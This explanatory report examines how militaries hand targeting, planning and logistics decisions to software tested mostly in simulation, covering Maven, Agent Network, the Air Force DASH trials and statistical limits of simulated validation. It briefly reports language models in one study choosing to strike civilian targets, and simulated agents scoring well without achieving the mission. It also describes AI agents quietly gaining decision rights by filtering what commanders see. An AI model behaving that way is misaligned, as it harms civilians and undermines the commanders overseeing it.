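# Delegating Military Command Decisions to Algorithms Validated Only in Simulation

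## What does it mean to delegate a command decision, and to validate the algorithm that makes it?

Command and control (C2) is a commander's exercise of authority and direction over forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment used for it. Decision-support systems, which rank, recommend or draft options while a person formally decides, date from the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins et al., 2026) describes how early systems relied on intricate decision trees, while newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Armed forces now use such software to find and rank targets, draft plans, pair weapons with targets and reallocate forces. Developers have tested much of it mainly in simulators. Some has gone into combat without a published operational test, which is a trial by a system's real users in conditions close to those of actual use.

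How worrying that is depends on how much of a decision the software actually makes and how much anyone knows about its performance.

### Command, control and decision rights

Command sets the intent, which covers what the force is trying to achieve and how much risk it may run. Control adjusts what the force does as events unfold, within the bounds that command has set. *Understanding Command and Control* (Alberts and Hayes, 2006) classifies changes to the intent once an operation has begun as command, and changes to roles, responsibilities or the allocation of resources as control.

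Alberts and Hayes also insist that intent means little without a position on risk. Suppose a program flags a vehicle as a possible missile launcher whenever its confidence passes 80 percent. Lowering the threshold to 60 percent would make it flag more launchers, but also more trucks. Setting the threshold is therefore a decision about acceptable risk and belongs to command, though the person who sets it may be an engineer who has never met the commander.

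A decision right is the authority, formal or actual, to settle a given question. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that the usual definition of command and control leaves open who performs each function, so an analyst can describe a shift in who actually decides before settling whether doctrine permits it. Following Alberts and Hayes, they look at who decides what, who communicates with whom, and who knows what. New software can change all three at once, often without anyone explicitly deciding to reorganize.

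### The decisions inside one air strike

The air tasking order schedules planned air strikes. It normally covers 24 hours and usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare. Targets that turn up after the order goes out need a faster process, called dynamic targeting, which sometimes has to finish in minutes. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides dynamic targeting into six steps. Suppose a drone's radar picks up a vehicle that might be a mobile missile launcher.

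- *Find.* Somebody has already decided where the drone should look, following the commander's priorities. Staff in the air operations center now decide whether the detection meets the criteria for a potential target.
- *Fix.* The staff decide whether the vehicle really is a launcher, where exactly it is, how urgent it is and how long it will stay vulnerable. They may have to pull a sensor off another job to find out, which is a decision in itself.
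- *Track.* They decide which sensors stay on the vehicle. If they lose it, they may have to go back to fixing or even finding it.
- *Target.* They decide what effect they want and which aircraft and weapon should produce it. They check the no-strike list, the rules of engagement, the law of war and the likely harm to civilians, and they obtain approval. This is often where the time goes.
- *Engage.* Someone confirms that the target is hostile and gives the order, which the weapon's operator has to receive and understand.
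- *Assess.* Analysts judge whether the strike had the desired effect and whether to recommend another.

The six steps involve well over six decisions, made by people at different levels of command. The joint force commander can delegate the authority to engage urgent targets to the air component commander, who can pass it further down, for example to the chief of combat operations. For some sensitive targets, someone above the joint force commander holds that authority. The Air Force generally advises delegating engagement authority to whichever command post has the best information and can talk directly to the weapon's operator.

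The Air Force has also divided battle management into smaller parts, with automation in mind. DefenseScoop reported in 2025 that the service's model has 13 subfunctions, each representing one decision. One is whether an object of interest should become a target, and another is which available weapon system would best destroy it. The purpose, according to Brown in *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, is to help people make better decisions faster than their adversary.

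Speed is valuable here because a launcher that drives away can fire tomorrow. But the U.S. Air Force warns that less time for coordination raises the risk of friendly fire, civilian deaths and two aircraft attacking the same target. Planners may also give less thought to fuse settings or the direction of attack, or divert an aircraft that carries the wrong bomb. The Air Force adds that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy". In the terms above, control then continues without command, which can happen even when no software is involved.

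### Degrees of delegation

Richard and colleagues cite a division of automation, from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), into acquiring information, analyzing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. This locates the machine's work in the process. How much authority the machine has at that point is a separate matter, and it comes in degrees:

- The system filters information. It goes through the radar returns and shows the staff only the ones that look like launchers.
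- The system recommends. It ranks the launchers and proposes an aircraft for each, and nothing happens until a person approves.
- The system acts unless vetoed. It assigns the aircraft, and the order goes out after thirty seconds if nobody objects. A distracted officer has now consented.
- The system acts alone. People learn of the assignment afterwards.

A single product can automate different steps of a decision to different degrees. For example, a force may require human approval for every weapon release but let software alone select which radar returns humans see.

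The formal degree of delegation can also differ from the real one. In de facto delegation, people approve a system's output so regularly that the system in effect decides. An approval rate is not proof of this, because officers who accept 98 out of 100 recommendations may have stopped checking, or may have checked every one and found two bad ones. The difference is whether they would have noticed a bad recommendation, which depends on their time, their other sources of information and their automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

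Filtering probably deserves more suspicion than it gets, even though it looks like the most harmless degree of delegation. If a system receives 1,000 detections in a day and passes 40 to the staff, who reject 10, people have made 40 decisions and the software has made 960 that nobody reviewed. Staff can object to a bad recommendation because it appears on their screen, but they never see a launcher that the filter discarded. Richard and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, models that pursue a goal over many steps with limited human direction. An agent that chooses which sources to query determines what information the commander has to reason with, which gives it decision rights that nobody may have meant to give it. Wood and colleagues note that framing effects, in which the wording or layout of options sways the choice between them, can also undermine a commander's judgment,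 even when every option on the list is sound.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification checks whether a system or simulator meets its specification. Validation checks whether it matches the real world closely enough for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that a simulator may be used for a stated purpose. These definitions follow the Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), where they were written for simulators. The first two also apply easily to the algorithm under test.

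| | The targeting algorithm | The simulator that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Does the code rank targets by the rules in its specification? | Does the simulated radar behave as its designers specified? |
| Validation | Do the vehicles it ranks highest turn out to be launchers, in the places and weather where the force will use it? | Do simulated launchers move, hide and show up on radar as real ones do? |
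| Accreditation | No exact equivalent. An official decides whether to field it. | Has the responsible test agency approved it for this particular test? |

An algorithm can match its specification and still be useless, for instance if the specification describes launchers that the enemy stopped using last year. The decision to field an algorithm is also different from testing it. Richard and colleagues distinguish testing, which produces data, from evaluation, which judges the data against stated criteria. The authority that decides on fielding then weighs that evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule. It can knowingly field a system with gaps in its evidence, and in a war that may be the right decision.

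When testers try an algorithm only in a simulator, what they learn about it depends on how valid the simulator is. The US Department of Defense therefore accredits simulators only for a specific intended use. A simulator approved for training staff officers, for example, is not automatically approved for testing an algorithm that ranks targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether foreign forces in American military simulations look and behave realistically, so an algorithm that wins in simulation has defeated, at best, an official estimate of the enemy.

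A companion manual, the Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), adds rules for simulators that stand in for live trials. Testers must compare the simulator with live data that weren't used to build it. They must also list the conditions they left out, because a simulator can be valid under some conditions and not others. If no live data exist, they may be unable to accredit the simulator.

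The manual also distinguishes random error, which shrinks as the number of runs grows, from systematic error, which does not. If *b* is the simulator's constant error and σ is the spread of results from run to run, the expected squared error of an average over *n* runs is *b*² + σ²/*n*. For an algorithm that succeeds 80 percent of the time in the simulator but would succeed 70 percent of the time in the field, the random error is about 4 percentage points after 100 runs and about 0.4 after 10,000. The additional runs make the estimate look very precise, but it is still 10 points too high.

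### The ladder of evidence

Pure simulation, in which the forces, sensors and weather are all software, ranks lowest. Its strength is that testers can run thousands of battles. The department accepts it for threats testers cannot obtain, scenarios too large or dangerous to stage, and forces that are unavailable.

At the next level of testing, engineers connect real equipment, such as a radio or command terminal, to the simulated battle (hardware-in-the-loop) or have real operators take part in it (human-in-the-loop). These tests can reveal late messages, incompatible data formats and screens that tired people misread, but the enemy and the terrain are still simulated.

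A live exercise uses real forces, terrain and weather. It also produces data for checking the simulator, in a loop the Department of Defense describes as predict, test live, refine. However, friendly troops play the opposing side.

Section 139 of Title 10, the part of American law on the armed forces, defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for use in combat by typical military users (reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*). For major programs, the contractor's employees may take part only in the support roles they would fill in combat. Earlier developmental testing mostly checks whether a system meets its technical and contractual requirements. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) explains that the operational test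 determines whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system. It also catches problems nobody thought to look for. *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), by a National Academies panel, argues that a simulation often cannot reveal failures that only operational experience brings out, because engineers usually build simulations before much of that experience exists.

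Monitored use is the highest level of validation and the only one that involves a real enemy. The 2023 National Academies committee says it is certain that fielded AI models will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It recommends recording the model's inputs and outputs, detecting when its performance drifts, retraining it, and testing the new version on both old and new conditions. This requires instruments on the platform and a data link to send the records back, and the committee doubts that forward units will have the bandwidth.

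More realistic tests do not make simulation redundant, because realism is expensive and live trials are few. Twenty live trials without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 14 percent. Simulation can search for rare failures in a way that no test range can. A sensible program therefore uses both, and Congress has written a version of this into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, a major weapon program may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed an operational test, and an assessment based exclusively on computer modeling or simulation does not count as one. However, this condition applies to production, and the same section provides for cases in which the department puts a system into operational use before the full-production decision, with the test report to follow as soon as practicable.

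### What "not validated beyond simulation" covers

The phrase "not validated beyond simulation" covers two kinds of algorithms. Some are research systems that have been tested only in simulation. Others are in service, perhaps in combat, but no operational test of them has been made public. With a research system, the danger is that someone might decide to field it because of its simulation scores. With a fielded system, that decision has already been made, and outsiders cannot see what it was based on. Fielded systems also do not always go through the usual acquisition process. The few AI capabilities that the 2023 committee knew of in major Air Force programs were added outside that process, after fielding.

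Outsiders often cannot tell whether a fielded system has had no operational test or whether the test was just never published. The Pentagon's director of operational testing may send Congress a classified annual report, but must also provide an unclassified version. The Department of Defense also requires its staff to protect any simulator validation report that shows a weakness an adversary could exploit. This is reasonable, because such a report could show an enemy how to fool a targeting system, but it means that the reports most useful for judging a system are among the least likely to become public.

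Secrecy can make a well-tested system look untested by hiding its test reports, or make a poor system look better than it is by hiding its failures. Wood and colleagues concede that writing about the more secret systems takes educated guesswork. Richard and colleagues, who reviewed 240 documented testing practices, caution that any shortfall they report applies only to the documented record, because classified programs may already have addressed it.

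## Which military decisions are being handed to automated systems?

Software is now involved in most of the decisions from spotting an object to firing at it, and increasingly in planning and supply. A person still formally approves nearly all of these decisions. The long-standing exception is defense against incoming missiles, where the United States has let machines fire on their own since the 1980s.

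The table gives one American system for each kind of decision because the American record is the fullest. "Fielded" means that forces use the system, whether or not anyone has tested it properly.

| Decision | System and status | Output | Who formally decides | Public testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and identifying objects | Maven's image recognition (fielded) | Labels on drone and satellite images | An analyst, who confirms the label | Army exercises, with a few accuracy figures |
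| Nominating and ranking targets | Maven Smart System (fielded) | Ranked target lists | The commander, after legal advice | Army exercises, mainly on speed and staffing |
| Pairing weapons with targets | Maven Smart System (fielded) | A ranked list of units that could strike | The officer who orders the strike | Army exercises, some with live rounds |
| Drafting courses of action | Agent Network (launched June 2026) | Options for the commander | The commander | Promised, with no results at launch |
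| Allocating forces and supplies | Joint Sustainment Decision Tool (in development) | Advice on supplies and risk | Presumably commanders and their logistics staff | None mentioned in official testimony |
| Engaging incoming missiles | Automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot (fielded since the 1980s) | Interceptor launches | The operator who switches the mode on | Aegis and Army air defense appear in the Pentagon's annual test report |

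Public evidence is most limited for the newest systems. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has entries for Aegis modernization and the Army's integrated air and missile defense but none for Maven. It covers the year to September 2025, so it could not have included Maven's use in the war with Iran. It also lists two reports to Congress on the Joint Fires Network, a battle-management platform that complements Maven.

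A missing operational test matters because systems often perform poorly in these tests. Between fiscal years 2016 and 2024, the office judged the effectiveness of 167 systems and found 89 effective. In 2025, it found four of 11 effective.

### Detecting and identifying objects

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had more drone video than its analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, runs the program and praised it to Congress in May. He said analysts had typically spent sixteen-hour days searching the footage for tiny anomalies (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). Google supplied the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over.

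Project Maven is the whole program, which includes models that recognize objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the platform where people see the models' detections alongside a great deal of other information, and act on it all. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

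The platform first gathers data. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. These can include drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts previously had to collect this material from separate systems, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the program, estimated that collecting it took 97 percent of their time.

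Image-recognition models then search the pictures, and the platform draws a yellow box around anything they classify as a potential target. Analysts who used to search for objects such as mobile missile launchers themselves now check the labels on objects the system has already marked.

An analyst who checks the system's boxes can cover far more ground, as intended, but is less likely to find a launcher without a box around it. In tests with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the models also recognized objects less reliably than human analysts did. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes soldiers from the same corps who noticed that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed. They were able to work with the developers to improve it because the developers were nearby.

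### Nominating and ranking targets

A detected vehicle is only a candidate. Somebody still has to decide whether it belongs on the target list, and how high.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains how American commands prepare planned strikes. The commander asks for options. An intelligence staff builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches munitions to the targets, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff write orders from it.

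Maven makes the target list faster to build by cross-referencing military databases with open sources, probably including social media. Officers can ask it for radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and it ranks the results by strategic importance, according to Klare (2026) in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. After a strike, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

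Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. But whether a radar station matters more than a communications node depends on the commander's goal, so setting the criteria for ranking targets is part of command, as is setting a detection threshold. A low rank can also exclude a target in practice if the database holds thousands of targets and the force can strike only a few hundred a day.

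Accounts differ on how much of this a language model does. Maven has included Claude, a model from the AI company Anthropic, since late 2024. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that coordinates other modules and simplifies the operator's work but does not directly recommend targets. Klare says Claude and Maven together produce the ranked lists. Both accounts could be right if Claude turns an officer's question into a query and other software does the ranking. Testers would then have to check the query as well as the ranking, because if Claude misreads the question, the ranking can be correct for a query the officer did not intend.

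### Pairing weapons with targets

Once a user picks a target, Maven proposes and ranks aircraft, artillery or other assets that could hit it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel, choose one, order the strike and watch the effects on sensor feeds, all within Maven. In Army units, Maven sends the target data and fire orders to the artillery once a person has approved them, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Staff previously needed eight or nine systems for this work.

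The best-known evidence in Maven's favor comes from the 18th Airborne Corps, which developed its version through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Each exercise progresses from basic simulations to units firing live rounds at practice targets. The corps's first experiment, in August 2020, did not go very well. But by 2022, about 20 people could match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000.

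That would be a large saving even if the comparison were off by a factor of ten. But the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the corps's leaders judged progress by how efficient targeting was. To judge the quality of the decisions, one would also want to know how many wrong targets each cell chose.

Probasco describes the exercises as operational tests within the development process. Developers work alongside the soldiers and revise the software in 90-day cycles, unlike in the independent tests that the law requires for major programs. This is probably a very good way to improve software, but a worse way to find out how soldiers would cope without the developers present.

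Army leaders hope that firing units will eventually make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour about which targets to choose and which to dismiss. If 20 people split the work and only one person works on each decision, each person has 72 seconds per decision.

### Drafting courses of action

A course of action is a candidate plan for which forces do what, where and when. Maven already generates courses of action for strike units, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

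Language models could extend this to broader questions. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said they help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. They can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. In a 2023 Palantir demonstration, an analyst asked an AI assistant about battlefield conditions, received several courses of action and set parts of the plan in motion from the same window. The demonstration showed planned capabilities, so it is weak evidence of what commanders use today.

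The model inside the system can also change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk, which requires contractors to remove Claude from their Pentagon products. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. A replacement model can use the same interface, but the old model's test results do not automatically apply to it.

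The Pentagon unveiled Agent Network on June 25, 2026. Its AI agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds, according to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, from the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Palantir and the newer company Lumbra are contributing the technology, and the American commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe are partners. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, lists operational planning and predictive targeting among the network's purposes.

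The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken literally, there is no particular reason to doubt this, but the agents also filter the intelligence, and the statement does not cover what they leave out.

The department also promises rigorous testing and operational evaluation throughout development and fielding. It published no results with the launch.

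Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) presents a more basic objection from Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. A language model can perform only a limited number of operations for each token, the unit of text it processes. Sikka argues that the model cannot reliably do a task that needs more computation than that. This limit matters for a single short answer, but less for an agent, which can reason at greater length or hand a calculation to an ordinary program. Old or incomplete intelligence seems a more likely source of bad options than too little computation.

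In the same article, a defense intelligence official outside the program said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was talking about agents across the department. In May, Stanley counted more than 60,000 agents on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, and most of them presumably do paperwork.

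Other planning tools are at an earlier stage. Stanley also described Ender's Foundry, a project to build a simulation for developing new tactics, using data from live exercises. The Air Force has tried planning software in simulated battles.

### Allocating forces and supplies

Faster targeting creates a supply problem because artillery that fires more often runs out of ammunition sooner. Officials concede that Maven has done less for supply than for targeting. In September, Stanley said the Pentagon was "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, and asked whether those chains could support a war lasting months or years.

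Indo-Pacific Command is working on a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool with money and technical help from Stanley's office. Stanley called it "an AI-native decision layer for sustainment and risk", which gives little detail about what the tool does.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a version of Maven, not yet built, that would draft orders to resupply artillery. Staff now forecast how much ammunition the units will need, find out how much they have, write an order and plan the delivery. The stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate, and much of the coordination happens by voice, email and chat. Maven would combine the target list with live stock figures and constantly update a draft order. A commander would review the order and decide when to send it.

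Their second proposal is for the air tasking order. Planners have to match targets with weapons, weapons with aircraft, and aircraft with crews, escorts and tankers. If one match fails, they may have to redo several others. Recently, planners have kept much of the target list in spreadsheets and slides, which different commands struggle to keep consistent. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the long lead time repeatedly frustrated its commander, General Tommy Franks, when he wanted a few dozen existing targets moved up the schedule.

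The allocation step has been compared to the parcel routing that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do. The arithmetic seems similar, but a parcel company does not have to plan around an enemy who studies its routes and attacks its vans. An allocation program that performs well on past schedules could still be predictable enough for an opponent to exploit.

They also argue that the data is a bigger obstacle than writing the software. Much of the necessary data exists only in files that individual units have designed for themselves. If they are right, the first supply tools to reach commanders will depend on data that people in the field already distrust.

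### Engaging incoming missiles

In air defense, armed forces delegated the decision to fire decades ago. Aegis protects Navy ships and the groups they sail with, and Patriot is the Army's ground-based system. Both entered service in the 1980s with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules people wrote in advance. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that when operators activate the automatic mode, these systems can fire at incoming missiles and aircraft by themselves.

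Navies automate missile defense on ships because crews have so little time to respond. Suppose a missile flying just above the sea at 300 meters per second, slightly below the speed of sound, comes over the horizon 25 kilometers from a ship. The crew has about 83 seconds until impact, and the interceptor needs some of that time to reach the missile. If the missile is three times as fast, the crew has about 28 seconds. When several missiles arrive together, requiring a human decision about each would let some through.

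People still decide in the automatic mode, but earlier and less often. An operator judges that the threat is serious enough, and the sky clear enough of friendly aircraft, to switch the mode on. That judgment covers every engagement until someone switches the mode off. If an airliner enters the area ten minutes later, the operator has in effect already decided how the system will treat it.

This precedent supports delegation more than critics of military AI sometimes acknowledge. Missile defense is a narrow task in which hesitation can kill the whole crew, and the system can use speed, altitude and course, which are comparatively easy to measure. Even so, Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft. The precedent is weaker for target lists, because there are far fewer clues to what a parked truck is and commanders usually have hours or days to decide.

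### Maven's spread through the armed forces

Maven spread quickly from the 18th Airborne Corps. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted 20,000 active users in 2025 and that every combatant command was using the system by March 2026. Combatant commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberwarfare.

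In May, Stanley told Congress that the platform had over 50,000 users. By September it had more than 100,000, according to James Mazol, a senior research official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Mazol also said it had 50,000 users in January, which does not quite fit with Stanley's similar figure for May and mention of a fourfold increase. They may have been counting different things, such as accounts and active users, but use clearly grew either way.

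The Marine Corps extended access to the Maven Smart System on October 1. Personnel at any level of the commands named in its instructions can now get accounts on the networks they are cleared to use (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The instructions added the Marine reserve command to the earlier list. In November, the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernization plans (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

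Palantir's Maven contract has a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and the Joint Fires Network in its 2027 budget. In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of September, which would give it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget.

Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to Stanley (quoted in Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). This is convenient for users, who no longer have to copy information between systems, but it also removes some chances to notice that two systems disagree.

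### The campaign against Iran

The largest known use of Maven is Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. American forces struck about 13,000 targets over the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. By the White House's count, about 1,450 of these were industrial sites, 1,500 belonged to Iran's air defenses and over 2,000 were used for command and control.

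These rates do not show how long anyone spent on a decision, because staff prepare many targets months before a war and hundreds of people can work on them at once. They also do not show how much of the work the software did. Stanley testified that Maven and a second data platform "enabled" more than 13,000 strikes. That could mean that Maven nominated the targets, or only that someone looked at them on its map. The number of nominations that people rejected would be more informative, but the Pentagon has not included it in its public claims.

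CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but gives no baseline for the comparison. It also argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without losing analytical rigor. The public numbers from Iran cover how many targets the force struck and how quickly. They support the claim about speed but not the one about rigor, because a force using an error-prone system could also strike 13,000 targets.

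Stanley told Congress that the war was validating the Pentagon's approach "in real time" and that the question was no longer whether it works. The war did show, more convincingly than any simulator could have, that the platform could run under heavy use, with hundreds of people working in it at once. But validation also requires knowing how many of the 13,000 targets the system and its users identified correctly.

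CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days, and that people always make the final decision on what to shoot. Klare cites critics who worry that human approval could become a formality. An American missile hit a school in Minab on the first day and killed over 170 people, though it is unclear whether AI helped choose the target.

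### Systems in other countries

Israel, Ukraine and China all appear in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's survey of military decision-support software, but their systems do quite different things.

Israel has used two systems in Gaza: Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, six intelligence officers told the Israeli magazine +972 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its software was a set of tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently. If the officers are right, the military had in effect delegated decisions about whom to kill. Outsiders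 cannot tell which account is right because the military has published no test of either system.

Ukraine's Delta puts reports from drones, sensors and troops on a shared digital map. Ukrainian forces use it daily in the war with Russia, mainly to help commanders see what is happening, so it is more like early Maven than Lavender.

NATO bought its own version of Maven on March 25, 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*. *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reports that Poland signed a contract for Maven on November 27, 2026, worth around $300 million over five years. The system, codenamed Saturn, will cover every command and branch of the Polish armed forces. The defense minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the purchase followed three years of work, including many tests and exercises at a Polish training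 area. He also stressed that the servers, keys and information would belong exclusively to Poland. That would protect Polish secrets, but it would not help Polish officers judge when to distrust a ranking.

China has experimented with decision support for both tactical and strategic command, but much less is public about what its units actually use, so its work is the hardest to classify. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at a college of China's National Defense University had built a virtual commander that directs entire forces in computer war games. They kept it in the laboratory, where all the forces, including the enemy's, are simulated.

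## What have trials in simulation shown?

Since April 2025, the U.S. Air Force has been testing planning software in simulated battles in Las Vegas. In every trial with published speed figures, the software drafted options much faster than people did, and in one trial the best tool also made far fewer mistakes. Two smaller studies of other software are less encouraging. Simulated soldiers in the West Point study earned high scores without killing any enemies, and language models in the Oxford study sometimes chose to strike civilian targets.

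### How the DASH trials work

The Air Force calls its trials Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Its model of command and control covers 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, and each of the first three sprints focused on one of those 13, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*.

A trial lasts about two weeks. Teams of programmers, mostly from private companies, build a tool for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. The battle managers use the tool in a simulated battle and report problems, and the programmers revise it. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the trials, told SIGNAL Media that they also explore whether companies can supply usable tools, and how quickly. The trials have gone very well by that measure, but a tool that is delivered quickly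 may still not work well in a war.

In the first trial, in April 2025, battle managers had to decide which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable when a new object appeared. According to Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, they first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then faced similar but not identical scenarios with them. Their average decision time fell seven-fold, and the tools generated three times as many valid solutions, with errors about as common as people's. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since everyone went without the tools first, but practice alone is unlikely to explain a seven-fold change.

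### Ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2, in July 2025, was about choosing the best available weapon system for a target. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind the trials, said staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated this as a 400-fold difference in plans per second. Ohlund gave a figure of sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. If Ohlund's figure includes the time people spent choosing among the options, it is the more useful one.

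Officials also described the quality of the plans differently. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and gave The War Zone the example of a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target.

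Both descriptions can be true, because people make mistakes too. But the software produced about 30 times as many options, so if it is wrong as often as people are, somebody has to weed out about 30 times as many bad plans. A plan with the wrong sensor looks reasonable to anyone who has not checked both the weapon and the forecast.

Checking the plans could use up most of the time saved. If a battle manager needs one minute to check each plan, checking all ten brings the total to just over ten minutes, against 16 for the old method. Checking only the top-ranked plan brings the total to 68 seconds, 14 times faster than the old method. The saving depends heavily on whether the software ranks a good plan first. The tools ranked their plans, but the published figures cover the validity of the plans overall, not of the top-ranked ones.

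Capt. Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools also sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognize a message, which suggested that the Air Force should organize its data better. The programmers had only two weeks to build the tools, and Claude said that one for real use would take longer.

### How much evidence is in 6,000 plans?

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour to roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Solutions to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together, so they are weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than 6,000 independent solutions would be. For example, a tool that doesn't account for cloud can propose the same unsuitable weapon with 50 different aircraft.

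Statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups like this:

n_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here n_eff is the number of independent plans that would be as informative as the plans tested, N is the total number of plans, m is the number of plans per problem, and r is the correlation between results on the same problem. If r is 0, every plan is independent evidence. If r is 1, all 300 plans for a problem succeed or fail together, so the 6,000 plans are only as informative as 20 independent ones.

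The Air Force has not published a correlation, so the values below are only illustrations. The last column gives the 95 percent margin of error if 70 percent of the plans were valid.

| Correlation r | Independent results | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | ±1 point |
| 0.2 | about 99 | ±9 points |
| 0.5 | about 40 | ±14 points |

Some evidence suggests a substantial correlation. Henley reports that a single change to one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. At least two-thirds of that tool's bad recommendations therefore had the same cause. If the same flaw affected several of the 20 problems, even 40 independent results would be an overestimate, because the formula treats the problems as unrelated.

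The Air Force would learn much more by writing new problems than by having the software generate more plans for the existing ones. With 20 problems and a correlation of 0.2, the number of independent results cannot exceed 100, however many plans the software writes. Spreading the same 6,000 plans over 200 problems, at 30 plans each, would raise that number from 99 to about 880.

The human side of the comparison is probably even less certain. A crew that writes three plans every 16 minutes would write about 11 in an hour.

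### Was the DASH-3 comparison fair?

DASH-3, in September 2025, produced the most impressive result of the series. Six company teams and one military team built tools to draft full courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel and timing. American, Canadian and British staff took part. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically needed about 19 minutes to generate courses of action, and 48 percent of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took less than a minute, and the best tool scored 97 percent.

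Ohlund explained the circumstances in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them one hour to solve problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship or investigating a strange electromagnetic signal. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.

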